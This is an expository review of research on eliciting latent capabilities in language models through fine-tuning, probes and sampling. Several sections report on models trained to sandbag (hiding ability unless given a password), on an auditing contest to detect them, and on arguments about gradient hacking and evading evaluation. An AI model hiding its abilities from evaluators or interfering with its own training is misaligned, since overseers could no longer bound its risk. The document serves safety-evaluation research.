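Full fine-tuning can adjust every parameter in the network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes what happens when training adjusts only a few random parameters and leaves the other billions fixed. If $A_0$ is the pretrained model's performance, $A_{\text{full}}$ its performance after full fine-tuning and $A_n$ its performance after training $n$ parameters, the share of the gap that the small change recovers is:

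$$R(n) = \frac{A_n - A_0}{A_{\text{full}} - A_0}$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If full fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 75%, recovering these shares would raise it to up to 57.5% and about 73%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between $n$ and $R(n)$. The fit held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes, and for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The parameters were chosen at random, and a better choice would probably require fewer, so these counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed.

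The argument for calling this elicitation is that such a small change can hold very little information. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each contain at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is too little to hold a general method for solving maths problems, let alone the facts and command of English that the method would need. If such a change recovers half of what full fine-tuning achieves, the rest of what the model needs to solve the problems must already have been in the network. *Quantifying Elicitation* therefore treats each trained parameter as a way to access knowledge the model already has.

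*Bits That Count* supports this with controlled experiments on whether a model has relevant prior knowledge. It uses excess description length, a count of the bits of predictive information that training adds, and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching the model to a comparable level. The pattern held for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The controlled experiments directly tie the small amount of information needed to prior knowledge. Without them, the result could be explained by some tasks being easy to learn.

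A small change can greatly raise a model's score just by correcting the form of its answers. If a model scores 10% on yes/no questions because it swaps the labels, one bit of information, telling it to swap them back, would raise its score to 90%. Donoway and colleagues likewise distinguish learning a task's format, which happens early in training, from acquiring a capability. Some of the gap closed by training a few parameters may therefore exist only because the pretrained model answered in the wrong form. Correcting the form counts as elicitation, but a better prompt might have done it without training.

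The number of parameters needed also depends on the kind of training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for correct final answers. They trained the 7B Qwen 2.5 instruction model on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and tested it on held-out ones.

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
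|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Both columns use the same model and task, so the base model's latent capability must also be the same. Yet a researcher would estimate it at 83% using SFT with 13 parameters and at 91% using reinforcement learning. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including incidental choices of wording. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer is right, so a tiny update can use all its capacity to improve accuracy. If they are correct, needing many parameters is poor evidence that SFT is teaching the model something new, since much of the extra capacity may go to learning style.

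The 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may also not have been a gain in reasoning. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues used a published GSM8K baseline of 88.2% for the same model before this training, and training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score only to 91.8%. Park and colleagues measured 91.6% for a 7B Qwen 2.5 model that wrote out its answers. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from differences in prompting or marking. Harder tests give stronger evidence of a gain in reasoning. Averaged over six sets of maths problems, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full training. All of those runs used reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of the model's latent capability than of what SFT would have brought out.

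Training a small fraction of a model's parameters can still mean training millions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices, which are the only parameters trained. Ward, Riechers and Shai used the thinnest possible version, rank 1, on a 32B Qwen 2.5 model and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance that full fine-tuning gave. But Morris and colleagues point out that rank-1 LoRA still trains about three million parameters in an 8B model. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 6 megabytes, enough space for several long novels. The argument that the trained parameters have too little room to store a new capability is strong at 200 bytes but weak at 6 megabytes, so at that size a reader needs other evidence that the capability was already there.

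### Models with a hidden capability

Nobody can check these estimates on an ordinary model, because its true ceiling is unknown. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a capability on purpose. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the test is how much of that score fine-tuning recovers without the password.

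They defined a model as having a latent capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. This is stricter than "whatever training can bring out". Asking the model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. The password counts as a reasonable prompt because it contains no information about how to solve any problem.

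Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering MMLU exam questions. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing the models. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which the model can memorise and which carries little information, whereas each line of a worked solution is further evidence that the model should perform at its full ability.

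Fine-tuning on one area usually restored accuracy on others too, both across branches of maths and between maths and code in a model that had been locked on both. A handful of maths solutions can't have taught the model to program, so the transfer to code is unusually clear evidence that fine-tuning elicited a capability the model already had. This suggests that needing few demonstrations and transferring widely are good signs of a latent capability in models whose history is less clear.

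Fine-tuning also failed to recover the locked model's full capability in several cases. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama but often stayed well below its own score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on. On code critiques, training on good reference answers also left a large gap. The gap almost vanished when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had originally been trained to imitate, so the shortfall came from a mismatch between the locked model and the source of the demonstrations. Training on kinds of problems that Greenblatt and colleagues had never locked did little to unlock the others.

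Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model produces one. On the maths problems, the locked model imitated a model so weak that training seldom found a good solution to reinforce. Sampling and reinforcement learning both miss a capability the model has in this case, because when pass@k is close to zero for any practical $k$, reinforcement learning has almost no right answers to reward.

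These locks may be easier to undo than whatever keeps a capability hidden in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks trained to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Networks that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that acquired it through later fine-tuning, but fairly few demonstrations were still enough.

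In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues later made the test harder with "circuit-broken" models, in which training disrupts the internal activations behind the capability unless the password is present. Prompting could still recover the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on coding tasks. They recommend fine-tuning as the preferred method when an evaluator can use it.

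*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and another team had to find the ones that were sandbagging, or concealing their true ability in a test. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Fine-tuning on other tasks, where the models were not sandbagging, did not work.

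But the single demonstration sometimes improved the unlocked models too, which helps explain why the second team, even with training allowed, classified only two of the five correctly. Nobody had hidden any capability in those models, so either they were already performing below their latent capability or one example taught them something. The first explanation is much more plausible because one example contains so little information. It also means that a jump in accuracy after light training is normal, even when nothing has been deliberately concealed.

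A 2026 comparison is less favourable to SFT. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) gives scores for locked versions of a Mistral model, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve training:

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| SFT of a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 55.2% |
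| SFT of all parameters | 28.2% | 58.4% |

Full SFT would have put the password-locked model's ceiling about 30 points too low, and the five examples would have done the same for the circuit-broken model. The SFT scores for the password-locked model also varied widely from run to run, which suggests unstable training. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by training for many epochs, so a short or badly tuned run can make a model seem to lack a capability it has. A sensible estimate of either model's latent capability is the highest score that any method reached, treated as a lower bound.

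### Chess and the format of the prompt

Something similar to a password lock arose by accident when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, played chess. In experiments from 2024, the model had to choose the next move in a game. Some prompts gave the earlier moves as a single block of standard notation, beginning "1. e4 e5", while others split them between alternating user and assistant messages. Without further training, the model made illegal moves in about 5% to just over 25% of positions, depending on the prompt.

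Fine-tuning on good moves removed most of the variation among the single-block prompts, and five models trained with different instructions in that format played very much alike. Models trained on the message-by-message format still made more illegal moves and agreed less with one another. The two formats contain the same information about the game, yet accuracy after fine-tuning in one did not bound accuracy in the other. A researcher who had tried only the message format would have underestimated the ceiling on accuracy and might not have noticed, because training seemed to work within that format.

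None of the fine-tuned chat models played legally as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. The Instruct model made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions without any chess fine-tuning. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, relays a similar observation from the blogger Dynomight, who suspected that presenting a game as a chat makes a model play much worse. But the two models may differ in more than format, so the Instruct model's record doesn't prove that the chat model could have matched it.

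The gap between formats in the fine-tuning results may also come from the training setup. The runs used OpenAI's commercial service, which gives users little control over the method, and more examples or epochs might have closed the gap. If so, the format affects how much training elicitation needs, not the accuracy it can reach. On a limited budget, a score from one fine-tuning run in one format is still only a lower bound on latent capability, so a careful estimate requires trying several formats. The UK's AI Security Institute says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks.

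Lower bounds on capability are useful to a safety evaluator, but limited. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that precautions must cover at least what a model has demonstrated and must go further, though nobody can say with certainty how much further.

### When fine-tuning defines the ceiling

Since every method can fall short, it is tempting to define latent capability as the best result that any fine-tuning achieves. That definition settles the dispute by fiat. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's parameters, $F$ a set of fine-tuning procedures and $A(\theta_0)$ the model that procedure $A$ produces. The ceiling is then:

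$$C_F = \max_{A \in F} \text{Accuracy}(A(\theta_0))$$

No procedure in $F$ can beat $C_F$, because $C_F$ is the best score among them. If $F$ includes SFT, "SFT cannot take a model past its latent capability" is therefore true by definition for every model and task, including the one where SFT taught a model several hundred medical codes, and it describes nothing about neural networks. Defining latent capability as the base model's ordinary output accuracy would be just as uninformative, because every successful fine-tuning run would exceed it.

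To make the claim testable, a researcher has to restrict $F$ to something much less than full fine-tuning, such as 100 trained parameters or one demonstration, and then ask whether full fine-tuning goes further. The answer can depend on the limit chosen. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example where full SFT raises accuracy from 40% to 75%, training 100 parameters recovers half of that gain and training 10,000 recovers 95%. The ceiling is then 57.5% with the smaller limit and about 73% with the larger one, so full SFT exceeds it by 17.5 points in the first case and by less than two in the second. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against the number of trained parameters is more honest than picking one point, and a curve that rises steeply and then flattens is better evidence of elicitation than any single score.

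Even a ceiling based on the best current practice can rise as that practice improves. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that developers typically reach for a given amount of pretraining computation, using 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. They fitted this boundary on earlier models and checked it on later ones. It held up on four benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but kept rising in mathematics.

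On this definition, a maths model could exceed its latent capability one year and fall short of it the next, with no change to its parameters. The advance might reflect better elicitation of what pretraining had already supplied, but it might equally reflect better teaching after pretraining, or pretraining data with more maths in it. Zhang and colleagues' boundary can help a developer estimate what score to expect from a given budget, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

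A researcher can also avoid the circularity by measuring the ceiling without fine-tuning, for example by probing the base model, drawing a fixed number of samples, or giving a password-locked model its password. Fine-tuning could then, at least in principle, exceed the measured ceiling, and that result would be informative. However, each of these measures can underestimate the ceiling, for different reasons.

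### When elicitation supports an upper bound

Safety evaluators want to say more than that a model scored at least 60% on a dangerous task. They want grounds for saying that it would not do much better once in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the argument for such an upper bound into claims that developers could check. The setting is a model that may be underperforming in a test, perhaps on purpose. The developers fine-tune it on some tasks, test it on others and treat the test score as a bound. For that to work, three things must hold:

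1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming makes the training loss higher or the reward lower.
3. Where the loss or reward penalises underperformance, training removes it, from the test tasks as well.

The first claim can fail when there are few tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If a model sandbags on only one task, such as colluding with other models, that task might be in the test set, so training would not have stopped the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on tasks the models were not sandbagging on.

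The second claim fails when the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. SFT then trains the model to copy the worse performance, as it did when Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B. Even expert demonstrations can be worse than what the model could do if its best strategy differs from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might check less often and lose an advantage.

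The third claim depends on how well the training works. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a few may not be enough. If a model underperforms only in rare cases, those cases add little to the average loss, so training may not correct them. Gradient-based training might also be unable to reach some abilities. For example, a model could learn from experience over a month of use, while its developers had no practical way to train it over a period that long. The essay also considers gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately interferes with its own training, but treats this as speculative and presents the ordinary failures as the greater concern.

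Redwood Research supports the third claim by arguing that "do not underperform" is a simple rule. If a model has an ability and merely withholds it, little information separates its behaviour in the test from its behaviour in use, and a few training steps may remove the difference. This fits the password-locked models well, since one demonstration often unlocked them, but it fits MMLU less well, since that took hundreds of demonstrations.

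Experiments with locked models support the argument only by analogy, because researchers made these models underperform on purpose, and this may work differently from underperformance that arises on its own. The experiments can also show only that training recovers performance that somebody has already observed. Nobody can test whether fine-tuning would bring out an ability that no prompt, password or sample has ever revealed.

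Redwood Research applies the argument to a fixed model in fixed conditions of use, and considers separately what people could achieve by modifying the model. So even if all three claims hold, good evidence that a model will not exceed 60% in use is not evidence that it would stay within that limit after training on another 10,000 examples.

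## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Supervised fine-tuning could raise output accuracy without adding capability. If a network's middle layers already compute the right answer but its later layers make little use of it, training only has to change how they route it to the output. Alternatively, training could change the earlier layers so that they compute the right answer more often.

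An invented network shows the difference. For each yes/no question, its middle layer produces two numbers, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. The number $a$ reflects what the network has learned about the subject and is right for 80% of questions. The number $m$ reflects what people commonly say and is right for 50%. The later layers combine them into a score, and the network answers yes when the score is positive:

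$$\text{score} = 0.2a + 0.9m$$

Because $m$ has the larger weight, it always determines the answer, and output accuracy is 50%. A probe of the middle layer can read $a$, so it reaches 80% accuracy. If SFT changes the weights to 0.9 for $a$ and 0.2 for $m$, $a$ determines the answer instead.

| What SFT changes | Output accuracy | Refitted probe of the middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 50% | 80% |
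| Only the later layers | 80% | 80% |
| The later layers, and the earlier ones so that $a$ is right for 90% of questions | 90% | 90% |

The information inequality for activations and logits applies to one fixed set of parameters, so it allows either kind of change. To find out which occurs, researchers have to compare a network's internals before and after training.

### Wrappers

Early evidence for routing comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained small transformers on artificial strings of letters, so they knew which tasks each model had been trained on. They say a model has a capability if a linear probe at some layer can read the correct output for every input in a stated domain.

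In the main experiment, the models learned during pretraining to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, and Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could either learn to count "b" or keep counting "a" and add one. Jain and colleagues call an added step like this a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of a capability that stays intact.

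Jain and colleagues found wrappers mainly in models that had rarely counted "b" during pretraining. These models did well only on strings that followed the "one more" pattern. They then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve counting of "a". In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the parameters), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations.

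In a further test, the models were trained to count "a" again and became perfect at it after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn "a", and only succeeded at the higher learning rate. This difference is modest, but models that had practised "b" more often during pretraining relearned counting "a" much faster, in 100 to 1,000 steps.

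Although these tests show that the old capability survived, fine-tuning also added a new skill in some of the same experiments. When pretraining had included enough counting of "b" and some fine-tuning strings broke the "one more" pattern, the models went from poor to good at counting "b", even on strings without the pattern. Models with almost no practice at "b" also learned to count it if some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern and the learning rate was high enough. Whether SFT built a wrapper or a new skill therefore depended on the training data and the learning rate. The wrapper gives the wrong answer on any held-out string that breaks the pattern, because it only adds one to the number of "a"s.

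Jain and colleagues got similar results with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then to include them again. At the start of this second round, one of the models and a control that had seen no twists in pretraining both put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control, so the first model had kept much of the old ability. But after 3,000 steps, the first model reached 75% and the control 81%, which suggests that fine-tuning can also teach an ability that pretraining didn't supply, only more slowly. But the percentages are noisy. Another model's share fell from 88% to 50% between steps 30 and 300 of training that should have raised it.

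### Which layers change

If SFT mostly routes existing answers, the later layers should change most. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral-7B and in OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared base and fine-tuned activations using centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same way. In the 32B model, the score stayed above 0.98 through most layers and fell to about 0.94 at the end. When they fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

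However, training only the last layers worked badly. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and added trainable LoRA parameters to different combinations of blocks. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the 1B model scored 13.5% with only the last block trained and 19% with all five trained. In the larger models, training only middle blocks beat training all five. The 7B model scored 37.5% with one of the three middle blocks trained and 28% with all five. The 13B model scored 30% with all three middle blocks trained, 27% with all five, and 22% with only the first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adapting the output stage without changing the model's internal reasoning is not enough.

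The two findings are compatible. A small change in a middle layer affects the input to every later layer, and its effects can grow, so the layers whose activations differ most aren't necessarily the ones where training helps most. But success in the middle layers doesn't prove that SFT taught the model a new calculation. Those layers also move information between tokens, so an update there could move an existing answer to where it is needed.

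Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks between the base and fine-tuned versions. In the 13B model, this changed the MMLU score by at most 0.003, too little to identify the layers responsible for any improvement.

### Features that change while activations look alike

Overall similarity scores can hide changes that matter. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compares two measures on Gemma 3 1B, using separate copies of the model fine-tuned on different tasks. The first measure is the cosine similarity of the raw activations, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers can often attach a meaning to a feature, such as "programming code" or "polite greeting". After training on 2,000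 examples of logical inference, the results were:

| Layer (of 26) | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

A cosine of 0.96 between the old and new activations still corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new activations perpendicular to the old ones is 28% as long as the whole. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, adds that a few coordinates with very large values dominate raw cosines, so changes in the other coordinates barely affect them. The sparse features are more sensitive to change because each one switches on only when its input passes a threshold.

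A change in a feature does not by itself show that the model has gained a new capability. After training on arithmetic, a quarter of the disrupted features examined at layer 22 concerned programming code, which was unrelated to the task. The autoencoder was also trained on the original model and then kept fixed, so some of the drop may only mean that it describes the fine-tuned model's activations less well. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further fine-tuning, and only in a single small model.

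Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, looked for new patterns by hiding different combinations of words in a prompt and measuring how the model's confidence in a target answer changed. From these measurements, they calculated "interactions", which are effects that depend on a particular set of words. For example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together might add 0.41 to a model's score for "acceleration", an effect that disappears if any of the three is missing. They then sorted the interactions by whether SFT removed, preserved or created them.

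Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions tended to involve many words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. The preserved interactions were simpler and kept growing stronger after the set had settled. A few useful interactions emerged early, but many more emerged later, and most of these looked like noise. As these later interactions grew, the gap between training loss and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly removes noise and seldom teaches reliable new patterns.

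Zhang and colleagues' evidence fits elicitation, but their definitions make new learning hard to detect. They count an interaction as generalisable only if a second model with a different architecture has it too. If SFT taught the first model a valid rule that the second had never learned, the rule's interactions would fail this test and look like noise, however well they worked on held-out items. The "new" category, by contrast, overcounts new interactions, because it includes any that disappear at one checkpoint and return at a later one, even though the base model had them. They also used LoRA on models that had mostly been through instruction tuning already, so their results don't show what full fine-tuning would do to a base model.

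### Transferring probes from base to fine-tuned models

A more direct test is to fit a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. If it still works, SFT has preserved the signal that the probe uses. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this with probes that classify statements as true or false, using Llama 3.1 8B and a version fine-tuned with SFT on Tulu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers. They tested on each of six datasets in turn, fitting the probe on the other five.

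| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on SFT model | New probe on SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The old probe did at least as well as the new one on five of the six sets. Averaged over all six, the new probe's accuracy on the fine-tuned model was only about one point higher than the old probe's on the base model. By this measure, SFT barely raised the model's latent capability. But the training data was a general mixture rather than material on inventors or chemical symbols, so one wouldn't expect large gains. Judging whether a statement is true is also easier than producing the missing fact.

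Du and colleagues also looked at where the model stores facts. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer and one token at a time, to see which copies pushed the model's output towards "true". Across seven sets of statements, the maps of where copying had this effect in the base and SFT versions had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. The correlation was just as high, at 0.997, for the set taken from the fine-tuning data. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range of effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the comparison would miss subtle shifts.

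Fine-tuning may add new content even when storage locations stay the same. When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into its post-trained versions, the transfer nearly always worked, but it often failed in the opposite direction. The post-trained models could still use the old representations, but they had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. This asymmetry is hard to explain if SFT only adds a switch at the end of the network.

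Refusals of harmful requests show a much bigger change. The base model refused 21% of harmful prompts and the SFT model 99%. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts also differed greatly between the two. Removing the base model's direction from the SFT model left its refusal rate at 99%, but removing the SFT model's own direction lowered it to 79%. SFT can therefore substantially change an internal signal when the training data targets the behaviour, so the result for truthfulness may not apply to every skill.

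A probe fitted before fine-tuning can remain useful even after a substantial change in direction. Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. He then applied them to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from those base models using only SFT on about 800,000 samples. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees.

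| Base model | AUC of base probe on base model | AUC of base probe on SFT model | AUC of new probe on SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weight vector. In a simple model where the two classes form equal round clouds, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ leaves the old probe with $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a new probe could find. At 35 degrees, that share is 82%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.89 because AUC changes slowly near the top of its range. The old probes actually kept 88% to 98% of the separation.

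### Frozen and refitted probes

In Tsatsos's experiment, the ceiling appeared to stay roughly the same when measured with a frozen probe, which is fitted once and applied unchanged to later models. A refitted probe, which gives the updated ceiling, showed a rise in all four models, by at most 0.026.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and refitted probes as an OLMo-3 model went through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On their name-and-task questions, a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe fell only to 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the apparent loss. This was not SFT, but any training method that changes the activations can make a frozen probe overstate the loss.

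Refitting a probe has its own risk, because the new probe may learn to track something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares truth probes across 15 variants of an instruction. It trained the probes on prompts in which a model dealt with an ally, and also tested them on prompts in which the model dealt with a rival, whom it often deceived. In the most extreme variant, the frozen and refitted probes both scored a perfect 1.000 on the ally prompts. On the rival prompts, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080, which means the refitted probe ranked nearly everything backwards. If a model tells its allies the truth, a probe fitted on those prompts can learn either what is true or what the model is about to say. The two differ only on the rival prompts, so an ordinary validation set made up of ally prompts would have missed the problem.

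Freezing the probe is not a general solution either. In another experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, frozen probes fell to 0.282 when the task changed from using stated information to inferring it, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A drop in a frozen probe's score can come from lost information or a changed encoding, and a difference between two refitted probes can come from the model or the probes.

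The choice of layer also matters, because activations close to the output largely encode the token the model is about to write. If SFT makes more of the model's answers correct, a probe refitted there will become more accurate, even if the training only improved routing. In the invented network, changing only the later layers would raise the accuracy of a probe of the final score from 50% to 80%, while a probe of the middle layer would stay at 80%. A rise in the ceiling is therefore more convincing if it also appears in layers that don't yet encode the answer the model will give.

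### Does the ceiling move? The OLMo-2 checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B with the same kind of name-and-task questions they used for Pythia. Their measurements allow a comparison of output accuracy with both ceilings. *Legible Failures* (2026), which introduced this line of work, defines a legible failure as a case where the model writes the wrong task but a linear probe can still recover the right one. Averaged across models, when a model wrote the wrong task, probe accuracy was 19.6 points higher than guessing among the tasks in the prompt (95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6).

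The base version of OLMo-2-7B failed on 194 of 400 trials, and the SFT version failed on 58. Subtracting the failures from 400 gives the output accuracy:

| | Base model | After SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | 206/400 = 51.5% | 342/400 = 85.5% | +34.0 points |
| Probe accuracy | 78.7% (starting ceiling) | 95.3% (updated ceiling) | +16.6 points |
| Gap between probe and output | 27.2 points | 9.8 points | −17.4 points |

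If the probe figures cover the same trials, output accuracy after SFT was 6.8 points above the starting ceiling and 9.8 points below the updated one. Both the routing account and the new-computation account then seem partly right. The 34.0-point gain in accuracy equals the 16.6-point rise in the ceiling plus the 17.4-point narrowing of the gap between output accuracy and the ceiling. This is only arithmetic on averages, so we can't tell from it which changes caused which correct answers. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the model's own also rose from 0.367 to 0.667, which is further evidence that suggests better routing.

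Ravulapalli and Chadha don't say whether the probe figures cover all 400 trials or only the failures, which are the main focus of their other tests. All 400 seems more likely. No whole number of correct answers out of 194 rounds to 78.7%, and none out of 58 rounds to 95.3%, while 315 and 381 out of 400 give 78.75% and 95.25%, which match the published figures to within rounding. Still, averaging over several probes could have produced those figures from the failures alone.

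If the figures covered only failures, the conclusion would change. The probe would have been right on about 153 of the base model's 194 errors. Adding the 206 trials that the model got right gives about 359 trials, or 90%, on which either the output or the probe was correct. The fine-tuned model's 85.5% would fall below that more generous ceiling. Even if the figures do cover all 400 trials, the fine-tuned model's lead of 6.8 points over the starting ceiling is only about 2.5 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent. That is good but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

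Ravulapalli and Chadha also don't make clear whether they refitted the probe after SFT. They say they used the same instrument throughout, which could mean the same probe or the same procedure for fitting one. This matters less for the direction of the result, because changes in encoding usually make a frozen probe less accurate. If a frozen probe rose from 78.7% to 95.3%, the right task must have become easier to read from the activations.

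Each prompt contains its own answer, so a higher ceiling on this task doesn't mean that SFT supplied missing facts. The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, and SFT may have made the model better at finding the right task in the prompt and bringing it to that point. This would really improve retrieval and raise the ceiling measured there. A more powerful probe with access to every token in the prompt could find the task without that improvement, and might have scored close to 100% on the base model too.

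Most of the improvement came with the SFT checkpoint. Preference training then reduced the failures only from 58 to 49, and reinforcement learning reduced them to 48, while probe accuracy levelled off. Ravulapalli and Chadha used public checkpoints, so they had no control over the training data. They generated names and tasks at random, so the exact test prompts were almost certainly new to the model, but the fine-tuning data may have included many similar exercises. Without versions of the model trained on different data, nobody can tell which examples raised the ceiling. There are also no checkpoints from within the SFT stage, so we can't tell whether the probe improved before the output, or whether either was still improving when training stopped.

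## Accuracy over epochs on facts in the training data

The OLMo-2 checkpoints show a model only before and after SFT. Tracking how accuracy develops requires testing a model after every epoch on questions it is known to have trained on. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did this with medical codes and found that SFT raised output accuracy on those codes far above the ceiling measured by sampling before training. With other training data, however, some examples stay unlearned after many epochs, and learning new facts can make a model lose facts it already knew.

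### Learning 800 medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 800 of the 18,961 concepts in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), including both common and rare terms. They left out terms that never appear in curated annotations, so that each sampled term may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Each answer is a code, so it is either right or wrong. They phrased each question five ways, for 4,000 training examples per epoch. They then trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for up to 20 epochs with a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

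They measured latent capability on the base model by sampling 50 answers per term at temperature one. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge. To test the output, they took the model's most probable answer, which was right for 22 of the 800 terms before training. The rise from there to 71.9% by epoch 20 depended heavily on what sampling had found beforehand:

| | Facts with latent knowledge | Facts without it |
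|---|---|---|
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Mean time to first right answer | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Fastest gain | 21.1 points per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7 points per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| End of gains | By epoch 10 | Around epoch 20 or later |

Within the first group, facts that the base model got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 epochs to learn on average, and the others took 3.4. This is expected if SFT first raises the probability of answers that the base model already gives some of the time. But SFT then also taught the model most of the facts that it had not gotten right in any sample.

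### What the learning curve counts

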